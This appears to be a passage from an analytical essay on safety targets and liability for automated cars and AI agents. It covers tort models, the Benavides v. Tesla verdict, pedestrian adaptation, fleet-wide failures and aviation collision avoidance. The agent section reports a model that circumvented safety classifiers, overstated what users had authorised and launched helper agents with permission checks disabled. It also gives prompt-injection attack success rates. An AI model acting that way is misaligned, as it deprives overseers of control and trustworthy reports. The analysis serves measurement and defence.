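In the model, the operator and the victim both take due care, because each pays for an accident if they alone were careless. The manufacturer spends the right amount on research because it pays for the remaining accidents. Operators would use their robots too much unless the manufacturer charged them for use, and nothing limits how often bystanders expose themselves to risk. The model covers only robots that need a human operator, so it fits a supervised machine better than a robotaxi. Guerra and colleagues prefer their rule to Shavell's because it compensates victims, who would have little reason to sue if the state kept the money.

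Because r divides the whole expression, safer robots also make human care less valuable. Suppose better technology cuts every accident probability in the pedestrian example to a quarter. If the company is careful, the pedestrian's care now lowers the chance of an accident from 2.5 to 1 percent, which prevents an expected loss of 150 at a cost of 300. Due care no longer requires the pedestrian to take this precaution, and it is sensible to skip it.

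This complicates the prediction by Di and colleagues. They call it moral hazard whenever drivers take less care around automated cars than around other people, but some of that reduction may be efficient. Taking less care is harmful when people skip precautions that cost less than the loss they would prevent. None of these models can show how often people do this on real roads.

The models' results also conflict with some lawyers' view that liability slows the technology down. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' worries about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment, and consider the worries justified. But in *Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021), more people buy automated cars under strict liability for both drivers and manufacturers than under negligence, because buyers shift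 their liability to the manufacturer. Di and colleagues get a similar result when they let public fear of crashes reduce sales. Automated cars take 36 percent of the market when the standard is five times stricter on machines, and 28 percent when it is five times stricter on humans. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on how heavily a company discounts future sales against present lawsuits.

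### The reasonable computer driver

Someone injured by an automated car in America would usually have to bring a product liability claim and prove that the car's design or manufacture was defective. For complex software, that typically means paying experts to examine how it works. The expense may be worthwhile when someone has died, but hardly for minor damage such as a dented door.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, propose a simpler route, in which a court would ask whether the car drove in a way that would be negligent in a human driver and, if so, hold the manufacturer responsible. A person hit by a car that ran a red light would need to prove only that it ran the light, as they would against a human driver. Product liability claims would remain available for harder cases.

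One example shows the gap the proposal is meant to close. A manufacturer invites the owner to take a nap while the car drives. The car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, and the police arrest the sleeping owner. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would be responsible for the driving, which seems right, since nobody else could have stopped the car at the light.

A robot only executes an algorithm and cannot choose to be careful, which is why Guerra and colleagues object to applying negligence to robots at all. The proposal doesn't require such a choice. It judges the car's driving by the human standard and makes the manufacturer pay when the driving falls short, even if the manufacturer tested the software thoroughly. The rule therefore combines a fault standard for the car with something close to strict liability for the manufacturer.

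A more serious difficulty is that humans and computers find different things easy. A computer can watch in every direction at once, so the Hand formula might require it to take precautions that no human driver could. A car held only to the human standard could lack a cheap improvement and still not be negligent, leaving the injured person to rely on a product liability claim. The human standard is more useful for matters of judgement, such as slowing down outside a school at drop-off time, where people already have a good idea of what a careful driver does.

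The proposals place different burdens on the injured person.

| Proposal | What triggers payment | Does the manufacturer pay if the car drove as well as a careful person? |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability for defects | A defect in the car that caused the harm | Only if the car was still defective |
| Koopman and Widen's computer driver | Driving that would be negligent in a human | No |
| Guerra and colleagues' residual liability | Harm from the robot's decision, with no careless operator or victim | Yes |
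| Shavell's strict liability to the state | Any harm to the other party | Yes, but the victim doesn't receive the money |

Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* proposes eventually replacing these lawsuits with a system of manufacturer responsibility, and compares the change to workers' compensation. Victims would not have to argue about fault under such a system, but the pedestrian example suggests that it should keep some defence for serious carelessness by others.

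Koopman and Widen also want the computer driver to be held responsible for its part in crashes that someone else mainly caused. They describe an automated car that turns left across a speeding oncoming car because it predicts that the other driver will turn off the road. The other driver goes straight on, the automated car stops in the way, and several people are hurt. The company blames the speeding driver, but a careful person would have let the other car pass before turning. Under comparative negligence, the company would pay part of the damages, so it would still have a reason to fix the prediction.

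### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on fault shared between a driver and a car's software involves a system the driver was supposed to supervise. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

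In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33 percent of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The compensatory damages are Tesla's 33 percent share of a total loss of about $129 million.

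Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and reports that a business coalition urged the court in July 2026 to vacate the verdict. The coalition argues that the verdict would create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry.

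Under the Hand formula, a manufacturer must fit a feature that costs less than the loss it prevents, even if other manufacturers don't fit it. Hand reached a similar conclusion in 1932, in a case about tugboats without radios. Industry practice may still be good evidence of what a feature costs and how well it works.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the judgment reversed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, failing that, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

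The case exposes a weakness in dividing damages when one party is predictably careless. Suppose inattentive drivers cause an expected loss of 1,500 per car, and a better system for checking their attention would cut this to 500 at a cost of 600. Due care requires the system, because it prevents a loss of 1,000. But if a manufacturer leaves it out and courts assign it 33 percent of the fault, it pays only 495 in damages, less than the system would have cost. The pedestrian example avoided this problem by assuming that everyone responds to incentives, but a driver reaching for a phone may not be thinking about liability.

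Punitive damages can restore the incentive to take care, but that is not their legal purpose, and a jury has no reliable way to choose the right amount. The verdict is weak evidence of how courts would treat a fully automated car, because McGee was still responsible for driving.

### Liability as a safety target

Liability makes companies pay for harm, which gives them a reason to take precautions even if no regulator has specified them. Strict liability creates the broadest incentive, since the company pays for the harm whichever precaution it missed. But neither strict liability nor negligence limits the total harm.

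In the pedestrian example, a careful company and a careful pedestrian still have an accident in 4 percent of encounters, so a thousand encounters would produce about 40 accidents and two thousand about 80. The company pays for none of these accidents under negligence and all of them under strict liability with a defence, but even then it will keep adding trips as long as each one earns more than it costs. A regulator who considered 40 accidents too many would have to restrict the number of trips or demand more care than the Hand formula requires.

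The liability rule with the lowest total cost may allow more crashes than another rule. In the simulation by Di and colleagues, the lawmaker's optimal standards led to slightly more crashes than equal standards while automated cars were in the minority. The lawmaker was minimising the combined cost of crashes and precautions, and the savings on precautions outweighed the cost of the extra crashes.

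Damages also come late. The Key Largo verdict came more than six years after the crash. Insurers can charge for risk sooner, but a new company with little money may risk causing harm it could never pay for, and a bankrupt manufacturer has nothing left to lose if its old robots cause harm.

Courts also look at one case at a time. Koopman and Widen point out that a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and they would treat a computer driver the same way. This protects the individual victim, but a judgment against a company is therefore not evidence that its fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. A company's success in court doesn't show that its fleet is safe either, since a fleet can be dangerous without being at fault.

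Koopman and Widen therefore want a fleet to do better than human drivers on two measures, at-fault crashes and all crashes. They would let a company call a crash not its fault only if its share of the blame was negligible, perhaps less than a few percent. A company with a 33 percent share, as Tesla had in Key Largo, would have to count the crash as at-fault.

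## When other agents adapt or run the same software

Estimates of the irreducible risk floor hold other people's conduct fixed, and comparisons with human drivers take the human crash rate as given. Both will change once automated cars are common. People learn how the cars behave and act differently around them, as drivers do in the liability model by Di and colleagues. Automated cars also change which people still drive. Thousands of these cars may run the same software, so one mistake can appear in all of them at once.

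### The crossing game

When a pedestrian and a car reach a crossing together, each gains if the other waits. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse such encounters. His shorter account, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), compares them to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians usually yield, even when they have the right of way, because they would suffer far more in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

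A pedestrian who reasons like this steps out only if

value of not waiting > p × L

where p is the chance that the car fails to stop and L is the loss from being hit. Suppose not waiting is worth 1 and a collision costs 1,000,000 (all the numbers in this example are invented). If one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, stepping out has an expected loss of 100, so the pedestrian waits. If an automated car fails once in 10 million times, the expected loss is 0.1, and the pedestrian walks.

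The car must still have room to brake, and the pedestrian must be able to tell that it is automated. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell* identifies this second condition. With the numbers above, if all cars looked alike and a tenth of them had human drivers, the expected loss would be about 10 and people would still wait. They would start stepping out only when the human share fell below about 1 percent. Robotaxis, however, are easy to recognise by their sensors.

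If pedestrians step out more often in front of automated cars, the safety benefit shrinks but does not necessarily disappear. Suppose people step out in front of human drivers 100 times per million miles and are hit one time in 1,000, which makes 0.1 collisions per million miles. An automated driver that hits them one time in 10,000 would cut collisions by 90 percent if people stepped out just as often. If they step out five times as often, the cut is only 50 percent. A test against a reference driver would still show 90 percent, because it doesn't measure how often people step out.

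Millard-Ball worries more about traffic than about injuries. He expects automated cars to move slowly through dense city centres, and thinks planners might respond by fencing off the road or giving streets over to pedestrians. A company can also respond by making its cars yield less, so the agent's policy depends on other people's conduct as well as affecting it. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (WSJ, 2025) reports that Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive. One man told the newspaper that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front.

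### Whether people take advantage of cautious cars

The best evidence on drivers comes from cut-ins. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* compares 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars with 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. Among cars travelling at similar speeds, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

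That finding fits Millard-Ball's prediction, but other results weaken it as evidence of danger. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymos (9.1 percent of cut-ins, against 14.4 percent). The car cutting in was typically about 7 kilometres per hour faster than the Waymo, so it was pulling away. Waymo's cars also leave more space in front of them, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone could explain the shorter accepted gaps. They recommend that automated cars plan for an extra two metres, though a larger gap might attract still more cut-ins.

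Other studies of drivers have conflicting results. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews evidence that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones, but warns that data recorded by the automated cars may be biased. According to *In the driver's mind* (2024), two studies found that drivers accept shorter gaps at junctions when the approaching car is automated. Studies that did not tell participants how the automated car would behave found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking. This suggests that people change their driving because of what they expect the car to do, though nobody has tested that explanation properly. If it is right, a car's reputation would affect its safety.

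For pedestrians, surveys tend to support Millard-Ball. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists an Australian survey in which 493 people were more willing to cross in front of automated cars in risky situations. But people do not always do what they say they will. In *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, Hulse (2022) observed 330 people encountering driverless pods in a shared space in London. At the crossing point, 89 percent did not wait for the pod, compared with 60 to 65 percent in earlier studies of human-driven vehicles. However, about half of those who did not wait went behind the pod, and 19 percent of those who crossed in front sped up. When people met a pod head-on along the path, 95 percent moved aside.

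Hulse concludes that the pedestrians did not take undue risks and that Millard-Ball's prediction failed, at least for now. The 89 percent figure leaves some room for doubt. The study had no human-driven vehicle at the same site for comparison, and the pods were slow and new to everyone. One man did deliberately stay in front of a pod and force it to crawl behind him.

In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used recordings from six American cities to train separate models of how pedestrians avoid collisions with automated and human-driven cars. The modelled pedestrians reacted sooner to automated cars and crossed more slowly in front of them. They also yielded more often and got into fewer conflicts, but those two findings come from encounters the models generated rather than from the recordings.

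There is fair evidence that people behave differently around automated cars, but little evidence that this has caused harm. Waymo's crash record is more reassuring than any of these studies. It already includes whatever adaptation had taken place by June 2026, and it shows 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark. But it can't show how people will behave after ten more years of learning that the cars stop.

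### Simulated people who do not learn

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a simulator validated under one policy can be wrong about another. Suppose a simulator predicts the chance of an accident under policy π to within one in a billion. If a new policy makes an odd move that causes a crash once in 100 million times, and the simulator doesn't model it, the prediction for the new policy is off by ten times that margin. Testing the simulator under π could not have revealed the error, because π never made the odd move.

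The argument proves that accuracy under one policy doesn't guarantee accuracy under another, but not that large errors are likely. A small software update presumably confuses few people. A developer can put a new policy in a few cars first and check whether other drivers follow, brake and cut in as the simulator predicted. That would catch common changes in behaviour, but not a reaction that occurs one time in 100 million.

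Learning creates the same problem even if the software never changes. The crashes Waymo reconstructed from Chandler happened between 2008 and 2017, before the drivers could have got used to robotaxis. To allow for learning, the floor would have to be the minimum of H(π, R(π)), where R(π) is the conduct that people settle into after living with policy π. A policy that always yields might do very well with today's pedestrians but much less well once they learn that they can step out in front of the car.

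### A benchmark that moves

As machines replace human drivers, the crash rate of the remaining human drivers depends on which ones stopped driving. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year. Careful drivers cover half of those miles and crash 2 times per million miles, and risky drivers cover the other half and crash 6 times per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that crashes once per million miles then takes over 40 million of the 100 million miles.

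| Miles that the fleet replaces | Rate among remaining human drivers | Fleet's rate compared with theirs | Crash involvements in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4.0 | −75% | 400 |
| 40 million by risky drivers | 2.7 | −63% | 200 |
| 40 million by careful drivers | 5.3 | −81% | 360 |

The fleet does far more good by replacing risky drivers than careful ones, but its safety advantage over the remaining human drivers then shrinks because they are safer on average. A company judged on that advantage would score better by attracting careful drivers and leaving drunk drivers on the road. The example understates the benefit of replacing risky drivers, because careful drivers would then encounter fewer of them.

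Waymo compares its cars with current human drivers, which is reasonable while its share of traffic is tiny. As that share grows, a regulator could freeze the benchmark at the human crash rate from before Waymo's cars arrived, but human crash rates also change for other reasons, so a frozen benchmark goes out of date. Teoh and colleagues report that human drivers in Phoenix had 4.42 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2021 and 5.55 in 2024. Waymo's rate in 2024 was 0.96, which is 78 percent below the 2021 human rate and 83 percent below the 2024 one. It would help to publish both comparisons together with the city's total crashes.

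The number of injured people per mile can make a fleet look safer or more dangerous than it is. It falls as the fleet grows, even if the fleet's cars crash as often as before. Suppose cars meet at random and every car, whoever drives it, is in 10 crashes per million miles. Each crash involves two cars and injures two people.

| Fleet's share of traffic | Fleet cars in crashes, per million fleet miles | Separate crashes, per million fleet miles | People injured, per million fleet miles |
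|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Half | 10 | 7.5 | 15 |
| All | 10 | 5 | 10 |

When the fleet is half of traffic, five of its 10 crash involvements are with its own cars. Those five make up only 2.5 separate crashes, so the injury figure falls by a quarter. Early on, when the fleet is small, the measure would make it look twice as dangerous as human drivers with exactly the same crash involvement, because an all-human population would have 10 injured people per million miles.

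### Copies that fail together

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo came up behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software may have wrongly predicted where such a vehicle would go next, and calls the situation "exceptionally rare".

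It was rare for the fleet as a whole, but not for a car that had just come up behind that pickup. Let c be the chance that some confusing situation arises on a given day, and q the chance that a car fails when it does. Each car's daily chance of failure is c × q. An analyst who treats two cars as independent multiplies their chances, while the true chance that both fail also depends on their facing the same situation:

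- independent estimate: (c × q)²
- shared cause: c × q²

If c is 1 in 10,000 and q is one half, the independent estimate is 1 in 400 million and the true figure is 1 in 40,000. The estimate is too low by a factor of 1/c, which is 10,000 here, so the error grows as the situation becomes rarer.

With these numbers, a fleet of 1,000 cars averages one failure every 20 days, whether the cars fail independently or from a shared cause. Independent failures happen one by one. With a shared cause, about 500 cars fail on the same day, roughly once every 27 years on average, so a few years of driving would probably include no failures. The two fleets are equal under a limit on harm per mile, although 500 cars stopped at once could keep ambulances from getting through.

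Designers make the same assumption of independence within a single car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two "independent subsystems" to detect each object. If two sensors each miss an object once in 30,000 times, and their misses are independent, both will miss it about once in 900 million times. Conditions that tend to impair both sensors, such as thick fog, would make joint misses more frequent.

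Shared software also has a large advantage, because one correction reaches every copy. Waymo estimated that all 444 cars covered by the recall had the defect, and it updated them all between 20 December and 12 January, faster than anyone could retrain 444 human drivers. But an update can spread a new defect just as quickly, and the fleet is now ten times larger. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November it recalled all 4,488 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

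Cars can also fail together without a software defect, because they face the same conditions. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and needed towing, and Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that they blocked traffic. Nobody was injured, so the incident would barely affect an injury rate. On 18 November, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service during heavy flooding, having already reduced the fleet as the storm approached (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Two cars were recorded as disabled that day. Central control probably prevented more, but it also left all riders without service at once.

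Agents running the same software can also collide with each other. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise robotaxis, in April and May 2023. They don't give the causes, and two incidents are weak evidence. But two identical cars on a narrow street may both wait and then both go, because nothing in their software makes them act differently.

### How aviation judges collision avoidance

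Aircraft designers had to solve that problem decades ago. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which directs the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate by radio so that one aircraft goes up and the other down. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, a rule based on their radio addresses breaks the tie.

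Engineers judge such systems by a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system / near-collisions without it

A near-collision usually means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. To estimate the ratio, engineers build an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft meet, based largely on radar recordings. They draw many encounters from it and simulate each one with and without the system. The ratio's numerator includes any near-collisions the system causes.

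The American standards body ASTM set limits of this kind for smaller drones in its 2020 specification F3442. The risk ratio may be at most 0.18 when the other aircraft broadcasts its position and 0.30 when it does not. The corresponding limits for coming within a wider margin of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically are 0.40 and 0.50. Because the limits are separate, a drone's developer cannot use good average performance to hide poor performance against aircraft that are hard to detect.

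For airliners, the model must also state whether the other crew obeys. Here is an invented example.

| Other aircraft | Near-collisions without the system | With the system | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the system, crew obeys | 600 | 30 | 0.05 |
| Has the system, crew does not obey | 100 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Does not have the system | 300 | 60 | 0.20 |
| All | 1,000 | 130 | 0.13 |

If half of the equipped crews disobeyed instead of one in seven, the overall ratio would rise to about 0.22, even with the same software and encounters. Engineers can recalculate the ratio whenever they learn something new about how crews behave.

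A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany showed how much TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, depends on both crews obeying it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at the same height. An air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew obeyed TCAS, but the Russian crew kept following the controller, who did not know what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

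TCAS had given each crew an instruction that was safe only if the other crew followed its own. International rules have since made pilots more predictable by making clear that they should follow the system even when a controller contradicts it. A later version of the software also relies less on both crews complying, because it is better at reversing its advice when the other aircraft does not.

A regulator of automated cars could ask for a similar table, with separate rows for attentive drivers, drivers who exploit the car's caution, copies of the same software and other companies' cars. The rows would need updating as people adapt, because an encounter model built from old recordings has the same weakness as Mobileye's simulator. The risk ratio also leaves out how often encounters happen, and a model of two aircraft at a time can't represent 500 cars stopping on one afternoon. Such mass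 stoppages would need their own limit, such as a maximum number of cars out of action at once in one district.

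## Targets for software agents that act for users among other agents

A software agent is a language model with tools that let it send messages, spend money or edit files for a user. Like a car in traffic, it works among other agents, because its user, the people who write what it reads and the AIs it deals with all affect whether harm occurs.

Much of the method for cars also applies to software agents, including the sum for expected harm, and some of the work is easier. A tester can rerun software from a point in its log, while reconstructing a car crash takes an engineering firm. A user can also reduce the harm afterwards by restoring a deleted file from a backup.

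Safe-distance rules carry over less well to software agents, because they depend on the physics of braking and nothing comparable limits what requests an email can contain. Developers can still impose hard limits. If a payment system rejects any purchase above $200, the limit holds whatever the agent has read, as long as the agent cannot change it.

### Users who give a wrong order or approve without looking

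Suppose a user tells an agent to delete last year's invoices, forgetting that an audit is under way. If the rule is to do what the user asks, the agent has made no mistake, and an at-fault rate would not count the loss. An involvement rate would count it, so a developer would score better if its agent noticed the audit in the user's calendar and asked first.

Asking can go too far. A developer who wanted a low at-fault rate could make the agent seek approval for everything, so that every harmful action carried a user's consent. This is the software version of the car that brakes for a plastic bag. Users who see hundreds of harmless requests will probably stop reading them. Suppose an agent proposes 10 harmful actions in every 10,000 and its user catches nine of them, which leaves one. An update then cuts the harmful proposals to 2 in 10,000, but the user now trusts the agent and catches only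 a tenth of them. Harmful actions rise from 1 to 1.8 in 10,000, although the agent itself has become five times better. (The numbers are invented.)

One remedy is to take some of the checking away from the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published with the model in September, describes an "auto mode" in which a separate classifier blocks actions that look dangerous. This mode is now the default in the company's coding agent.

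The agent can also misjudge what its user has allowed. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, and a few in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long task may take hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent and events were independent, about 3 percent of tasks that need 300 completions would include one. The true share of tasks is lower, because 0.01 percent is an upper limit and such events probably cluster, but reading the figure as a rate per task would still be badly misleading.

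### Planted instructions

In a *prompt injection*, an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. Developers measure resistance by running many attacks in test scenarios and reporting the share that succeed.

Gray Swan, a security company, runs one such test with 37 scenarios. The test uses 1,804 attacks submitted in public competitions and selected because they worked against several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

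| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company had an attack success rate of 9.2 percent at 15 attempts, and most were between 24 and 53 percent. The result for Fable 5.1 is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so its true rate against these attacks could be from about 0.02 to 0.16 percent per attempt. Anthropic also warns that testing against a fixed list of known attacks can be falsely reassuring, because a model may resist them and still fail against new ones.

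It therefore also reports tests with an automated attacker, which Gray Swan trained on the test scenarios using earlier Claude models as targets. These are the results for Fable 5.1, with and without extra safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are filters that inspect what the agent reads before it acts. In the browser test, they also include the classifier from auto mode. The attacks in that test came from human testers who had worked against an older model.

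| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without / with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, without / with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% / 2.05% | 31 / 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% / 12.80% | 38 / 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07% / 0.07% | 2 / 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 2.64% / 0% | 10 / 0 of 110 |

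Anthropic calls the assumed attacker in the coding and computer-use tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance or get 200 tries unnoticed. That is fair, but the tests are easier on the model in one respect, because Gray Swan ran the trained attacker unchanged against the new model, while a determined criminal would adapt to it.

The two coding rows differ only in the attacker, but the attack success rate without safeguards is six times as high with the stronger one. The ranking of models also changes. The older Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker, which succeeded in 2.68 percent of attempts on Opus 5, but much worse against the stronger one, which succeeded in 90.93 percent. Each published rate applies to a specific model and attacker, so a target that names only the model has no definite meaning.

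It may be unclear which model the rate describes. When a safety filter for hacking or biology stops a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. In the first coding test, an older model answered 95 percent of the requests, and every successful attack was against that model. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself and resisted every attack among them, but those attacks may have been easier to resist, since the filter had let them through. The combined rate is the right one for judging a user's safety, because the user gets whichever model answers.

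Anthropic's chapter on prompt injection gives no attack success rate at which the company would hold a model back, but aviation's standard for small drones caps the share of near-collisions that may remain. Anthropic does define thresholds for other dangers. For covert influence campaigns, one condition of the upper tier is that the model can run a deceptive operation with less than 10 percent human oversight. A version of the new model with reduced safety training scored in that tier's range. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people, so the test could not show whether the model had crossed the threshold.

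A target needs separate limits for attacks by outsiders and misuse by users, because progress against one could hide a decline against the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted prompt injection at least about as well as Opus 5 in every test. But in tests of agents without the usual production safeguards, it refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models evaluated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

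OpenAI also publishes attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in material the agent reads succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77 percent of the time. When the attacker posed as the user and tried to override the system's instructions, the rate was about 0.05 percent. These figures can't be used to rank OpenAI's models against Anthropic's because each company used its own scenarios and attackers.

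### From a rate per attempt to a rate of harm

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker also learns from failures. If the chance per attempt rises steadily from 1 to 5 percent over those 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95 percent.

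The formula can also be too pessimistic. With safeguards on, 2.05 percent of attempts succeeded in the first coding test. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts would have breached about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker breached only 18 because the successes were concentrated in weak scenarios. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. The formula predicts near-certain success after 25 attempts. Developers should therefore publish the measured curve rather than leave readers to extrapolate from the single-attempt rate.

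Even a perfect curve gives only the conditional failure rate, qₖ, not how often agents encounter planted instructions or how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose one agent follows 1 percent of the planted instructions it encounters but reads only internal company mail, where it encounters 10 per million tasks. Another follows 0.1 percent but reads the open web, where it encounters 1,000 per million tasks. The agent with the better test score has 1 successful attack per million tasks, while the other has 0.1. TechRepublic likewise cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Severity also varies, and when Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand, it found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

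No attack succeeded in the browser test with auto mode on, but if the 110 scenarios were a random sample, up to about 3 percent of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable to these attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in its discussion of alignment tests that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

The risk ratio from aviation is useful here because it compares outcomes with and without a safeguard against the same attacker. For Fable 5.1 in the coding tests, the filters reduced successful attempts by a similar amount against both attackers, with a ratio of about 0.22. That consistency is encouraging, but the ratio for breached scenarios is 0.58 with the weaker attacker and 0.95 with the stronger one. The filters made each attempt much less likely to work but did little to stop an attacker with 200 tries. They would help more if the system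 also limited the number of tries, for instance by cutting off a source after a few suspicious messages.

Attacks are also correlated across users. An attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, and it may work on every agent that runs the same software, much as robotaxis with the same software can fail together.

### Errors that pass between AIs

Another AI can cause harm even when there is no attacker and no careless user. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* with 100 news articles. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles and tried to answer the questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 percent at the start to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.

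That is an average loss of about 6 percent of the remaining correct answers at each step. If a standard required each rewriter to preserve 90 percent of what it received, an average step would pass, but the chain would still lose more than a third of the correct answers. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and some of the styles, such as humour, made distortion more likely. Better models would lose less at each step, but they may be used in longer chains. With a loss of half a percent per step, about 61 percent of the correct answers would remain after 100 steps.

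Hammond and colleagues describe other significant harms that agents can contribute to together even when each one works as intended and behaves acceptably on its own. Agents that serve the same person may each reveal a little about that person, within their own privacy limits, but together expose a great deal. Two recommendation agents, one for news and one for social media, may each adapt to a user's views and together narrow those views faster than either would alone.

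Every agent in such a network could have an at-fault rate of zero even when the network causes harm. Involvement rates would include the harm, if someone noticed it, but would count it once for each agent. The target has to apply to the whole chain, for example as a minimum share of the facts in the first document that must still appear in the last. Somebody must then be responsible for the chain, which is straightforward when one company runs every agent in it and much harder when the agents have unrelated owners.

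### Finding the agent and step that failed

For teams that one company does run, researchers have tried to automate finding the agent that caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents that had answered questions wrongly. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their initial labels.

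Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models, mainly GPT-4o, with these results averaged over their test conditions.

| | Best method | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agent | 53.5% | about 21% |
| Correct step | 14.2% | about 12% |

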